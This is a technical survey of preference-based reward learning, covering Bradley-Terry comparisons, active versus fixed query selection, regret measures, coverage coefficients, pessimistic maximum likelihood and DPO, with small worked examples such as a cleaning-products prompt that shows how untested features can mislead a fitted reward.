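# Active and fixed queries in learning from human preferences: regret bounds, coverage and what carries over

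## Pairwise comparisons, linear rewards and ways of choosing the query

Methods for learning from human preferences find out what people want from a system by asking them to choose between its outputs. For example, someone asks a language model how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, the model writes two answers, and a rater marks the better one without having to score either. From many such choices, a program estimates a reward function, which assigns a number to every answer, and then looks for a policy (a rule that picks an answer for each prompt) whose answers get high numbers. A prompt and its two answers make up one query. A learner may have to take whatever queries arrive, or it may use the choices so far to decide what to ask next, and the mathematical guarantees differ between the two cases.

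The study of active queries grew out of the dueling bandit problem. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, journal version 2012) uses the example of a search engine that must find the best of K ranking functions. The engine mixes results from two rankings on one page and learns only from clicks, which indicate the ranking the user preferred. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought comparisons to deep learning. Contractors watched pairs of one-to-two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games and picked the better clip, usually within three to five seconds, and a neural network learned a reward function from their choices. This kind of reward learning has since become a standard way to fine-tune language models.

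### From a choice to a likelihood

Write r(x,a) for the reward of answer a to prompt x. The usual link between this hidden number and a visible choice is the Bradley-Terry model, under which a rater prefers a to a′ with probability

P(a beats a′) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,a′)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

If two answers have equal rewards, a rater is equally likely to choose either. The chance of choosing the better answer rises to 73% when the rewards differ by 1, 88% when they differ by 2, and 99.8% when they differ by 6, so mistakes become less likely as the gap grows.

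That last part is an assumption about people, and it is doubtful when the gap between two answers is large. Christiano and colleagues found it helpful to assume that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because human error does not fall to zero as the gap grows. With that correction, no answer has more than a 95% chance of winning a comparison. Some experiments cannot test the assumption. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, for example, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) draw their simulated raters' choices from a Bradley-Terry model, so the assumption holds by construction.

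Most of the theory also assumes a linear reward, r(x,a) = θ·φ(x,a), where φ(x,a) is a list of d known features of the answer and θ is a list of d unknown weights. For a language model, φ is typically the network with its last layer removed, and θ is the weights of a new last layer. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) use this model in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They note that it simplifies practice, because the theorems keep φ fixed, while training can also change φ in InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model.

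Because the reward is linear, the reward gap in a query depends only on the difference vector z = φ(x,a) − φ(x,a′), and the first answer wins with probability σ(z·θ). Two queries with the same difference vector are therefore equivalent, even if their prompts are quite different.

Now let y be 1 if the first answer wins and 0 if it loses. The log loss of a candidate θ is

L(θ) = −Σ [ y log σ(z·θ) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(z·θ)) ],

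with the sum running over all queries asked. The θ that minimises L is the one under which the observed choices are most probable, the maximum likelihood estimate or MLE. (This is ordinary logistic regression on the difference vectors, without an intercept.)

Pairwise comparisons cannot determine the overall level of the rewards, however many are collected. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to the wine-stain prompt leaves all the gaps, and therefore all the win probabilities, unchanged. More generally, two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt produce the same distribution of preferences, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization*. In the linear model, any feature that takes the same value for both answers, such as the length of the prompt, cancels in z, so its weight stays unknown. Researchers resolve this ambiguity by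 convention. Christiano and colleagues shift the fitted rewards to have mean zero, and Zhu and colleagues require the entries of θ to sum to zero.

The missing constant doesn't affect which answer to a given prompt is best, but it matters to anyone who needs an absolute reward level. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) studies learners that must stay close to a trusted baseline, using a safety test from ordinary bandits, where the learner sees numerical rewards. The test requires a lower bound on total reward, and comparisons may never supply a tight one. The paper shows that the unmodified test can make the learner lose reward at a constant rate forever, even if the learner knows the baseline's rewards exactly.

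### Four comparisons and two features

Suppose the reward depends on two features. The first counts the useful steps an answer gets right. The second is 1 if the answer warns of a real danger and 0 otherwise. Let the true weights be θ* = (1, 3), so a warning is worth three correct steps. For the wine stain, the model has three candidate answers, none of which contains a warning. A gets three steps right, B gets two and C gets one. Their features are (3, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0), and their rewards are 3, 2 and 1. A beats B with probability σ(1) = 0.73 and beats C with probability σ(2) = 0.88.

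Raters answer four queries, each comparing an answer like A with an answer like B on a different ordinary household prompt. All four queries have z = (1, 0). Suppose the better answer wins three of the four. The log loss is then −3 log σ(θ₁) − log(1 − σ(θ₁)), which is smallest where σ(θ₁) = 3/4, at θ₁ = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The true value is 1, so this is a good estimate. But the loss doesn't depend on θ₂, so every value of θ₂ fits the data equally well. Taking the shortest of the equally good vectors gives θ̂ = (1.10, 0).

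(Had the better answer won all four times, which happens 29% of the time, the loss would go on falling as θ₁ grew and the MLE would not exist. This is one reason why the theory confines θ to a ball of known radius. Deb and colleagues also add a small penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss.)

The design matrix V = Σ z zᵀ keeps track of which directions the queries have tested. Here it has a 4 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so it has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add λ to each diagonal entry. With λ = 0.1 the diagonal becomes 4.1 and 0.1. The uncertainty width of a difference vector z is

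width(z) = √(zᵀ V⁻¹ z).

The width is 1/√4.1 ≈ 0.49 for the tested direction (1, 0) and 1/√0.1 ≈ 3.16 for the untested direction (0, 1), which is the pure effect of a warning. Another 396 queries of the same kind would shrink the first width to 0.05 and leave the second unchanged. As λ goes to zero, the second width grows without limit.

The width earns its name through the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The error in an estimated reward gap satisfies

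|z·(θ̂ − θ*)| ≤ width(z) × √((θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ V (θ̂ − θ*)).

The last factor is the same for every z. Confidence theorems bound it with high probability by a term of order √d (up to logarithms), times a constant that depends on how flat σ becomes at the largest possible gap. Multiplying that bound by the width gives an error bar for the gap. V depends on the queries but not on the raters' choices, so the features are enough to compute every width before collecting any of them.

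A rarer prompt is about which cleaning products are safe to mix. One answer gets one step right and warns about toxic gas, so its features are (1, 1) and its reward is 4. The other gets two steps right but gives no warning, so its features are (2, 0) and its reward is 2. The difference vector is (−1, 1) and the true gap is 2, so raters would pick the answer with the warning 88% of the time. The fitted gap is −1.10, so a policy built on θ̂ gives the dangerous answer. The only sign of a problem is the width of this query, about 3.2.

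### Four ways of obtaining queries

How likely a learner is to end up in this position depends on where its queries come from.

In the simplest arrangement, the learner has no control over the queries. Someone draws prompts from a fixed distribution, an existing model writes the answers, raters label them, and the learner receives the finished dataset. It can read off each z and compute V, but it does not know the distribution the prompts came from and cannot request more comparisons of any kind. Zhu and colleagues analyse this case, using InstructGPT as their template. Rafailov and colleagues also assume a static dataset, and name this as the main difference between training language models on preferences and the dueling bandit setting. If one in a hundred prompts is about mixing chemicals, four draws will include none of them 96% of the time, and a hundred draws will still include none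 37% of the time.

A learner that can see a whole pool of unlabelled queries can do better by planning. It uses the features of every candidate pair to decide how many labels each should get, sends the queries out as one batch, and fits θ once at the end, so the raters' choices don't influence which queries are asked. Suppose the pool contains just the two kinds of query in the example, z = (1, 0) and z = (−1, 1), and the budget is four labels. Giving two labels to each kind makes both widths 0.71 (with λ = 0). Giving all four to the common kind would reduce its width to 0.50 but leave the rare kind's width infinite.

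*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) and *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) compute such plans for large pools. Scheid and colleagues defend the approach partly because waiting for each label before choosing the next pair is hard to organise. However, the answers must already exist, so a plan cannot cover those that a later, better policy would write.

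With adaptive queries, the learner sees each label as it comes in and uses the labels so far to choose the next query. The aim is still only a good reward estimate at the end. In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) let the learner choose both the prompt and the two answers, always taking the combination with the greatest uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues sketch a similar rule in a remark. In the example with λ = 0.1, choosing the most uncertain query each time means starting with the rare kind and then alternating, so four labels again give two of each kind.

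The rules for choosing queries differ in whether they use the raters' earlier choices. The rule that Zhu and colleagues sketch uses only the difference vectors, so with a fixed pool the learner could run it in advance and get the same queries. Das and colleagues weight each term z zᵀ by the slope of σ at the currently fitted gap. That gap depends on the raters' earlier choices, so those choices affect the next query. Christiano and colleagues used a cruder signal. They trained several reward networks and asked about the pairs on which the networks disagreed most, but this made performance worse in some tasks.

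The dueling bandit setting is also adaptive, but the learner is judged on every option it shows. *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gopalan, 2020) studies a version in which each round brings a new set of K options, drawn from an unknown distribution. The learner knows their features, picks two, and sees which one wins. The paper's Maximum-Informative-Pair algorithm first discards any option that is worse than another with high confidence, then shows the pair with the largest width among the rest. A learner that only gathered information could keep showing answer C if it made for an informative query, but this one has to stop once the data show that C is worse than A. It also can't choose the prompt, so it has to wait for a user to ask about mixing chemicals.

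Real training pipelines do not always fit one of these arrangements. Asghari and colleagues compare several on the same prompts. In their offline version, the initial model writes all the answer pairs, so the query distribution is fixed. In their plain online version, the current model writes sixteen answers to each prompt and the program picks two at random. This version does not select pairs for informativeness, but its query distribution still depends on earlier choices, because each batch of 64 choices changes the model that writes the next answers. Theorems that require independent draws from a fixed distribution therefore do not cover it. Another version uses estimates of reward uncertainty to guide the selection of pairs.

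### Measures of success

Suppose that prompts about mixing chemicals make up 1% of all prompts, both when raters label and when the finished policy is in use. Whether the fitted θ̂ = (1.10, 0) from above counts as a success depends heavily on the measure.

Log loss on the query distribution measures how well the fitted model predicts new choices of the same kind. It averages 0.590 per query for θ̂, compared with 0.580 for the true weights and 0.693 for guessing. Most of the 0.01 gap between θ̂ and the true weights comes from the one prompt in a hundred on which the fitted model is badly wrong. On a small test set, that gap would be hard to tell from sampling noise.

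Parameter error is the difference between θ̂ and θ*, here (0.10, −3), which has Euclidean length 3.0. In the V norm, which the confidence theorems use, its length is 0.20 (again with λ = 0), because V gives no weight to a direction that the queries never tested. A bound on the error in the V norm can therefore be true and tight while one of the weights is completely unknown.

Suboptimality is the true reward of the best answer minus that of the answer the final policy gives. The fitted policy picks A on household prompts and loses nothing, but it loses 2 on the mixing prompt. Zhu and colleagues average over prompts, which gives 0.02. Das and colleagues take the worst prompt, which gives 2. Scheid and colleagues do the same and call it simple regret. Mukherjee and colleagues count the pairs that the fitted reward puts in the wrong order, regardless of how much reward each mistake loses.

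What a theorem seems to show can depend on whether loss is measured on the worst prompt or averaged over prompts. Das and colleagues prove that a learner who draws prompts uniformly can be left with a constant suboptimality. Their construction has the same geometry as the example, with N prompts, all but one sharing the same difference vector, and a number of labels T much smaller than N. With probability at least 1 − 2T/N, the draws miss the odd prompt and every rater agrees, and the fitted model then gets the odd prompt wrong. The loss on that prompt is ln(N − 1), but the average over all N prompts is ln(N − 1)/N, which is below 0.001 for ten thousand prompts. The result therefore matters a great deal if a single bad prompt can do serious harm, but very little for average quality.

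Cumulative regret measures the options shown during learning instead of the final policy. It adds up how far they fall short of the best available option in each round. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives the two common forms. Average regret is the best reward minus the mean reward of the two options shown. Weak regret is the best reward minus the reward of the better option shown, so it never exceeds average regret. For the wine-stain prompt, where A, B and C have rewards 3, 2 and 1, four possible queries compare as follows.

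| Pair shown | Difference vector | Chance that the first wins | Average regret | Weak regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | (1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and C | (2, 0) | 0.88 | 1 | 0 |
| B and C | (1, 0) | 0.73 | 1.5 | 1 |

Comparing B with C gives a linear model exactly as much information as comparing A with B, but incurs three times the average regret. The only query with no average regret compares A with itself, which, as Deb and colleagues note, provides no information. A learner whose average regret is to level off must therefore eventually ask questions that give it almost no information. Under weak regret, the learner can keep pairing the best answer with any other answer indefinitely without adding regret.

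The four labelled queries in the example, each comparing an A with a B, incur a total average regret of 2 and a total weak regret of 0. Neither figure indicates that the resulting policy will recommend a dangerous mixture.

Papers define "strong regret" differently. Yue and colleagues measure an option's regret as the probability that the best option beats it, minus one half. Their strong regret is the sum over both options shown, which for B and C is 0.23 + 0.38 = 0.61. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, use the term for the regret of the worse option alone, here 0.38. Saha and Gopalan show that when rewards are bounded, regret in rewards and regret in win probabilities stay within constant factors of each other, so the choice of units matters little for rates.

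### When regret is the right cost

Regret is the natural measure when the person who compares the options also has to use them. Yue and colleagues' search engine is the clearest case, since every comparison is made by someone who is searching for something. The user sees a blend of both rankings, so it makes sense to count the regret from both. If the user can ignore the worse option and keep the better one, as with two drafts of an email, weak regret is closer to the real loss. Deb and colleagues describe the harm as a loss of trust, because a user who repeatedly gets two unhelpful answers has little reason to come back, however informative the comparisons were.

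In paid labelling, by contrast, a contractor loses nothing by reading two bad answers to a stranger's question, as Scheid and colleagues point out when they reject cumulative regret for their problem. Labels cost the same for good pairs and bad ones, so the relevant measures are the number of labels and the quality of the final policy. Busa-Fekete and colleagues make the same distinction for bandits in general, between regret, which depends on the options compared, and sample complexity, which counts every comparison equally.

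The best queries depend on whether the aim is to limit regret or the number of comparisons paid for at a flat price. To limit regret, most comparisons should involve options that could still be the best. In the algorithms of Yue and colleagues, about log K of the K options take part in roughly K comparisons each, and the rest drop out after about log K. They argue that earlier methods, designed for a flat price per comparison, put too much effort into options far from the best. That objection does not apply when raters are paid per comparison, and good options may even make bad queries. Scheid and colleagues give the example of two excellent answers with nearly identical features. Comparing them teaches the learner very little, and comparing one of them with a worse but different answer teaches it more.

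Low cumulative regret does not protect every user, either. Because regret is summed over the whole period, an algorithm can show many poor pairs early on and make up for it later. Mukherjee and colleagues give such over-exploration as a reason regret-minimising policies are hard to deploy. Deb and colleagues address it by scoring each pair by its better option and requiring that, after every round, the running total stay above a set fraction of what the trusted baseline would have scored. Any pair containing the baseline is therefore safe, so when the safety budget runs out, their algorithm keeps learning by showing the baseline next to an informative partner.

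Some systems must act for a user in every round but can choose when to request a comparison, so both regret and the number of comparisons matter. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (2023) gives an algorithm for this setting and bounds the two separately. Its regret is comparable to that of a learner that sees a numerical reward in every round. Over T rounds, it requests at most on the order of min{T, d²/Δ²} comparisons, where d measures the complexity of the reward class and Δ is the smallest margin by which the best action beats any other. If one action is clearly best in every context, Δ is large and the learner can soon stop requesting comparisons.

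## What a fixed, unknown query distribution guarantees

A learner that cannot choose its queries can still learn to predict raters' choices. Suppose that the queries come independently from one fixed distribution and that rewards are linear in the features. With enough labels, the fitted model will predict choices well on new queries from the same distribution, even if the learner never knows the distribution. This is the usual guarantee of supervised learning. It may not cover the answers that a policy picks using the fitted rewards, because those answers may look nothing like the ones that raters compared.

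### Predicting new choices

Zhu and colleagues give the guarantee as a lemma about the average Σ = V/n, which is the design matrix divided by the number of queries. Write Δ = θ̂ − θ* for the error in the fitted weights. With probability at least 1 − δ,

√(Δᵀ(Σ + λI)Δ) ≤ C √( κ²(d + ln(1/δ))/n + λB² ).

Here d is the number of features and δ is the chance of failure that the learner will accept. B is the radius of the ball assumed to contain θ*, λ is the small number added to the diagonal, and C is a constant to which the paper gives no value. The factor κ is the largest value of 1/σ′ over the possible reward gaps. If no feature vector is longer than 1, rewards lie between −B and B, and κ = 2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B). (The printed lemma has B where this formula has 2B. The proof uses 2B, because two rewards in that range can differ by 2B.)

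The left side is easiest to interpret when λ = 0. Then ΔᵀΣΔ is the average of (z·Δ)² over the queries, which is the mean squared error in the fitted reward gaps. It shrinks in proportion to d/n. The slope of σ is at most 1/4, so the errors in the predicted win probabilities are at most a quarter as large as the errors in the gaps. Strictly, this applies only to the queries already asked. But when queries are drawn independently, Σ approaches its expected value as n grows, so the mean squared error on new queries becomes nearly the same.

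The proof compares the curvature of the log loss with the noise in the labels. Because θ̂ minimises the loss, the loss at θ̂ is no higher than at θ*. Along the line from θ* to θ̂, the average loss curves upwards by at least ΔᵀΣΔ/κ, so θ̂ can only be far from θ* if the loss slopes steeply downwards at θ*. That slope is the average of z(σ(z·θ*) − y), which is rater noise with mean zero. Each of the d directions contributes about 1/n to the slope's squared length (measured by the inverse of Σ), so the total is about d/n. The error divided by κ is therefore at most about √(d/n), and multiplying by κ gives the bound.

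This argument treats the queries as given, so the only randomness is in the raters' choices. It holds for any list of queries, provided that nobody used those choices to decide what to ask.

The lemma generalises a result that *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) proved for d items with no features, where each item has its own unknown score. A query between items j and k then has a difference vector with 1 in position j, −1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. As long as the comparisons link all the items, the MLE's mean squared gap error is of order d/n whichever pairs the raters saw, and no other estimator can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

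The choice of pairs matters when the error is measured in Euclidean length. The upper bound of Shah and colleagues becomes d/(λ₂n), where λ₂ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of Σ and measures how well the queries test the least tested direction. For ten items compared equally often in all 45 pairs, λ₂ is 0.22. If the items form a chain and raters compare only neighbours, λ₂ is 0.011. The same number of labels gives a bound twenty times larger for the chain, because the score difference between its two ends is a sum of nine separately estimated gaps.

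The lemma gives no information about a direction that no query has tested. Let u be a unit vector in such a direction. The left side of the lemma is then at least √λ·|u·Δ|, so dividing both sides by √λ gives an upper bound on |u·Δ|. This bound never falls below C·B, however large n is, and the learner had already assumed that the weights lie in a ball of radius B.

### When a policy picks the highest fitted reward

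A greedy policy gives the answer â with the highest fitted reward. If a* is the best answer to the prompt, the loss is r(a*) − r(â). The fitted gap r̂(a*) − r̂(â) is zero or negative because â has the highest fitted reward, so the loss is at most the error in that gap. The prediction guarantee controls the error for typical pairs from the query distribution, but the pair (a*, â) may be far from typical. The policy also tends to pick answers whose fitted rewards are too high, because overestimating an answer's reward makes it more likely to rank first.

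Zhu and colleagues build an example with one prompt, four answers and three features. The feature vectors are (1, 1, 0) for a₁, (1, 0, 0) for a₂, (0, 0, 0) for a₃ and (0, 1, 0) for a₄, and the true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The rewards are therefore −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1, and a₄ is best. Raters compare a₁ with a₂ in n − 1 queries and a₂ with a₃ in one. No query includes a₄, but the linear model can still estimate its reward relative to a₃'s, because the features of a₄ and a₃ differ in exactly the same way as those of a₁ and a₂.

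Everything depends on whether the first feature is good or bad, and the lone comparison of a₂ with a₃ is the only test of it. The rater gets that comparison wrong with probability σ(−1) = 0.27. The MLE then gives the first feature a positive weight, and the greedy policy picks a₁ or a₂, losing at least 1. More data doesn't help, since the other n − 1 comparisons only pin down the second weight. The theorem puts the expected loss at 0.1 or more for every n above 1. (The written proof assumes n above 500 and is generous to the MLE. For large n the expected loss is close to 0.27.)

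The theorem's proof uses a different sampling distribution for each sample size n, although the theorem's wording suggests a single distribution that defeats the MLE at every n. In the proof, the decisive question appears exactly once however large n is, so its share of the queries is 1/n. If the distribution stayed fixed and the decisive pair made up 1% of queries, a thousand queries would include about ten comparisons of that pair. With ten comparisons, the majority is wrong 3% of the time and tied 7% of the time, and with a hundred the risk is negligible. If a fixed distribution includes any queries that test a direction, the error in that direction eventually shrinks like 1/√n, and the greedy policy's disadvantage disappears. If it includes none, no method can learn the weight in that direction from the data.

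So for every n there is a distribution on which the greedy MLE policy does badly at that n, but the example doesn't give a single distribution on which it keeps doing badly as n grows. If the decisive pair has a share of exactly 1/n, n independent draws miss it about 37% of the time and include it exactly once about another 37% of the time. This matters in practice because, where there is a long tail of rare kinds of query, a dataset of any realistic size will contain many that raters saw about once. Zhu and colleagues connect the failure to over-optimisation, in which the true reward first rises and then falls as a policy trains against a learned reward.

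### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

Their remedy is to choose the policy by its lowest plausible reward. The algorithm has four steps.

1. Fit θ̂ by maximum likelihood.
2. Form the set of all weights θ in the ball whose distance from θ̂, in the norm of the lemma, is within the lemma's bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, this set contains θ*.
3. For each candidate policy π, average the features of its answers over prompts to get φ̄(π), subtract a fixed reference vector v, and find the smallest value of θ·(φ̄(π) − v) over the set. Ignoring the ball, this is the fitted value minus an error bar, and the error bar is the lemma's bound times the length of φ̄(π) − v measured by the inverse of Σ + λI.
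4. Output the policy whose smallest value is largest.

Up to a constant factor, the suboptimality of the resulting policy is then at most

√( κ²(d + ln(1/δ))/n + λB² ) × ‖φ̄(π*) − v‖,

where π* is the best policy and the length is again measured by the inverse of Σ + λI. The last factor is the coverage coefficient. It depends on π* alone, whereas the bound for the greedy policy also involved whatever answer the policy happened to pick. To see why, split the suboptimality into three parts. The first is the amount by which the pessimistic value of π* falls short of its true value, which is at most twice its error bar. The second is the difference between the pessimistic values of π* and of the chosen policy, which is zero or negative because the algorithm chose the maximum. The third is the amount by which the pessimistic value of the chosen policy exceeds its true value, which is also zero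 or negative whenever the set contains θ*. Overrated answers do no harm, because pessimism never overrates anything.

The reference vector v is included because comparisons reveal only differences. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two answers whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The queries test only the second feature, so if we measure from zero, the error bar for either answer grows without limit as λ shrinks. If we measure from v = (1, 0), the length for the first answer is at most 1. Subtracting v shifts every answer equally, so it never changes a greedy policy, but it can completely change a pessimistic one, as the four-answer example shows. The table gives the lowest plausible lead of each answer over a₃ and over a₂ when n is very large. By then the data have fixed the second weight at 0.1, but a single vote still leaves possible every value of the first weight that the ball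 of radius 2 allows.

| Answer | True reward | Lowest plausible lead over a₃ | Lowest plausible lead over a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | −0.9 | −1.36 | 0.10 |
| a₂ | −1.0 | −1.46 | 0 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0 | −1.36 |
| a₄ | 0.1 | 0.10 | −1.26 |

Zhu and colleagues compute coverage with v = 0, which is the feature vector of a₃. The pessimistic policy then picks a₄ and loses nothing. But their rule of thumb is to set v to the feature vector that appears most often in the data, which here is that of a₂, since a₂ is in every query. The policy then picks a₁ and loses 1, whichever way the decisive vote went, while the greedy policy loses only 0.27 on average. The theorem still holds, but the coverage coefficient is now about √n, so the bound no longer shrinks as n grows. The vector v acts as a default answer, and the algorithm departs from it only where the data prove that another answer is better.

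Pessimism can also favour a harmful answer, because it penalises uncertainty rather than harm. No query in the wine-stain dataset tested the value of a warning, so pessimism penalises an answer for including one. On the prompt about mixing cleaning products, with v = 0, the answer with the warning has a fitted value of 1.10 and a width of 3.2, while the answer without it has a fitted value of 2.20 and a width of 0.99. Subtracting any positive multiple of the width increases the dangerous answer's lead.

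### How much coverage is worth

No other method can guarantee much better results on the same data. Let Λ be the coverage coefficient of the best policy with v = 0 and λ = 0. Zhu and colleagues prove that, when d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and n is at least a constant times dΛ², every method of turning the labels into a policy loses at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem with coefficient at most Λ. Doubling Λ therefore doubles the bound, as does discarding three quarters of the labels.

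The lower bound uses problems with d/3 equally common prompts, each with three answers. The third answer has zero features, and raters compare the other two with it. They compare the first answer in only a fraction 2/Λ² of the queries and the second in the rest, which leaves about 6n/(dΛ²) comparisons of the first answer per prompt. The first answer is slightly better or slightly worse than the second, independently for each prompt, and the learner has to tell which. With that many comparisons, it can't reliably detect a difference much smaller than Λ√(d/n), so it guesses wrong on a constant fraction of prompts when the difference is that small. Rewards are small in all these problems, so κ is a modest constant, and the lower bound doesn't show whether the factor κ in the upper bound is necessary.

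The learner can compute Σ and, given a sample of prompts, the error bar of any policy it can specify. It cannot compute Λ, because Λ depends on the best policy, and a learner that knew the best policy would not need the comparisons. An upper bound of order Λ√(d/n) therefore guarantees a good output only if the data cover the best policy, and the learner cannot tell from the data whether they do.

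Two weaker guarantees avoid this problem. The suboptimality bound holds with any other policy in place of π*, so the learner can choose a comparator, such as the model now in use, compute its coverage coefficient and bound how far the output policy can fall short of that comparator. Alternatively, the learner can compute the largest error bar over all pairs of answers to the same prompt. If it is small, the best policy has good coverage whichever policy that is, and the greedy policy is also close to optimal. This check is easy with a few dozen candidate answers per prompt but infeasible over every text that a language model might write. Both guarantees also assume that rewards are linear and that B is large enough.

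### General reward functions

The lemma gives a weaker guarantee for reward models that are not linear in their parameters. Zhu and colleagues prove a version for smooth nonlinear models, but it has an extra error term that does not vanish as n grows. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by not estimating parameters. Instead, they keep every reward function in a chosen class whose log-likelihood is within a set margin of the maximum. Their algorithm then picks the policy with the largest worst-case lead over a reference distribution of answers, which has the same role as v.

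Their coverage coefficient is the largest value of a ratio over all reward functions in the class, or zero if that value is negative. The ratio divides the average error in the reward gap between the target policy's answers and the reference answers by the root mean squared gap error on the query distribution. Suboptimality relative to the target is at most of order κ times the coefficient times √(ln N/n), where ln N measures the size of the class. For linear rewards, ln N is about d, and the bound recovers the result of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors.

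The coefficient is zero when the target policy and the reference are the same. Using the data's answers as the reference therefore ensures, with high probability, that the learned policy is at least as good as the policy that produced the data. This is the same tradeoff as in the table, where measuring from a₂ ensured only that the policy did no worse than a₂.

Zhan and colleagues also treat comparisons of whole sequences of actions, such as two runs of a robot. In ordinary reinforcement learning, with a numerical reward at each step, it is enough for the data to cover each step of the target policy separately. When the learner has only preferences between whole sequences, data with that coverage can leave the loss above a positive constant, however many comparisons there are. Covering whole sequences is far more demanding, because a policy that is twice as likely as the data to take the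 right action at each of 20 steps is about a million times as likely to produce the right sequence.

### Direct preference optimization

Most language model training adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model before preference training. The policy π then maximises

J(π) = average reward − (1/η) KL(π‖π_ref),

where the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the answers that π itself gives, and a larger η means a weaker penalty. The maximising policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref·e^(ηr). Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, inverts this formula. It treats (1/η) ln(π/π_ref) as the reward and fits π directly to the comparisons by log loss, with no separate reward model.

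*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that this shortcut requires much more coverage. Take three answers, and let π_ref give only the first two. Suppose DPO's implied reward is 0.01 too low on both. With η = 10, each of the two then has e^(−0.1) = 90.5% of the probability it should have. The missing 9.5% goes to the third answer, which nobody has rated. Because π_ref never gives that answer, the KL penalty is infinite. More comparisons of the first two answers would not help, because comparisons can't determine the level of the rewards, only the gap between them. Both implied rewards are off by the same amount, so the gap is exactly right and the log loss is already at its minimum.

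The two-stage method, which fits a reward model and then trains a policy against it, avoids this because the penalty is computed on the policy's own samples. If the learned rewards lie between −R and R, the final policy's divergence from π_ref is at most 2ηR, so the data only have to cover policies within that distance. (Song and colleagues call such methods online because they sample from the current policy, but the human labels still come from one fixed dataset.) For both DPO and the two-stage method, the shortfall in J is at most a constant times C√ε, where ε is the mean squared reward error on the data. C is the largest ratio π/π_ref over all answers, taken over all policies for DPO but only over policies within 2ηR of π_ref for the two-stage method.

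The first of these constants is at least the number of possible answers, because at least one answer has no more than the average probability. For ten-token answers from a vocabulary of 50,000, it is at least about 10^47. Language models give every text a nonzero probability, so the infinite penalty never occurs, but a constant this large still makes the DPO guarantee uninformative. The constant for nearby policies can also be large. Song and colleagues point out that a bounded divergence still allows ratios that are exponential in the bound, and they simply assume that the actual value is moderate.

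Their practical fix keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty estimated on unlabelled samples from the current model. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the divergence from 69 to 49. The drop in divergence fits the theory well, but the higher win rate is weaker evidence because any method that limits drift might also raise it.

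### Faster rates under a KL penalty

The penalty also makes the loss shrink faster as labels are added. A greedy policy with a gap error of 0.1 can lose 0.1. A KL-regularised policy shifts its probabilities only slightly when the error is small, and its shortfall in J is about η/2 times the variance of the reward error over its answers. For two equally likely answers with a gap error of 0.1 and η = 1, the shortfall is about 0.001. Because the shortfall scales with the squared error, which shrinks like 1/n with n labels, reaching a shortfall of ε takes about 1/ε labels instead of 1/ε².

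*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to prove the 1/ε rate when the data need only cover the best regularised policy. Earlier analyses either required the data to cover every policy or proved only a 1/ε² rate. The method is again pessimistic, and for linear rewards its coverage term is an average squared width. A nearly matching lower bound confirms that coverage must appear as a multiplicative factor in the number of labels needed. The paper works mainly with numerical rewards and extends the results to Bradley-Terry comparisons. For some other penalties, such as the chi-squared divergence, it obtains the 1/ε rate without pessimism or a coverage condition.

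These rates are for J, but the policy that maximises J may itself fall short of the best reward. Suppose π_ref gives the best answer with probability 1% and every other answer is worse by 0.36, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. With η = 10, the policy that maximises J gives the best answer only 27% of the time and loses 0.26 in reward on average. A larger η weakens the penalty, which reduces this loss but increases the statistical error. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, work out the trade-off for S prompts, A answers and numerical rewards. Let C be the largest ratio of the best regularised policy's probabilities to those of π_ref. Up to logarithmic factors, the best possible error is ηSAC/n while η is below √(n/(SAC)), and √(SAC/n) beyond that point. With SAC = 1,000 and n = 100,000, the error is about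 0.01 at η = 1 and levels off at about 0.1 from η = 10. A learner that weakens the penalty enough to get close to the best reward therefore has the slower √(SAC/n) rate.

With the penalty in place, even the greedy MLE has a guarantee, which Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best regularised policy never gives an answer more than e^η times as often as π_ref does, so data that cover π_ref also cover every candidate for the best policy, at worst e^η times less well. This is consistent with the four-answer example, because the best answer there appears in no query and the coverage that the theorem requires is infinite. The number of comparisons needed for the guarantee includes a factor of 6η·e^(2η+1), which is about 120 for η = 1 and 80 billion for η = 10. In place of this worst-case factor, the pessimistic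 bounds of Zhao and colleagues contain the actual coverage, which may be far better.

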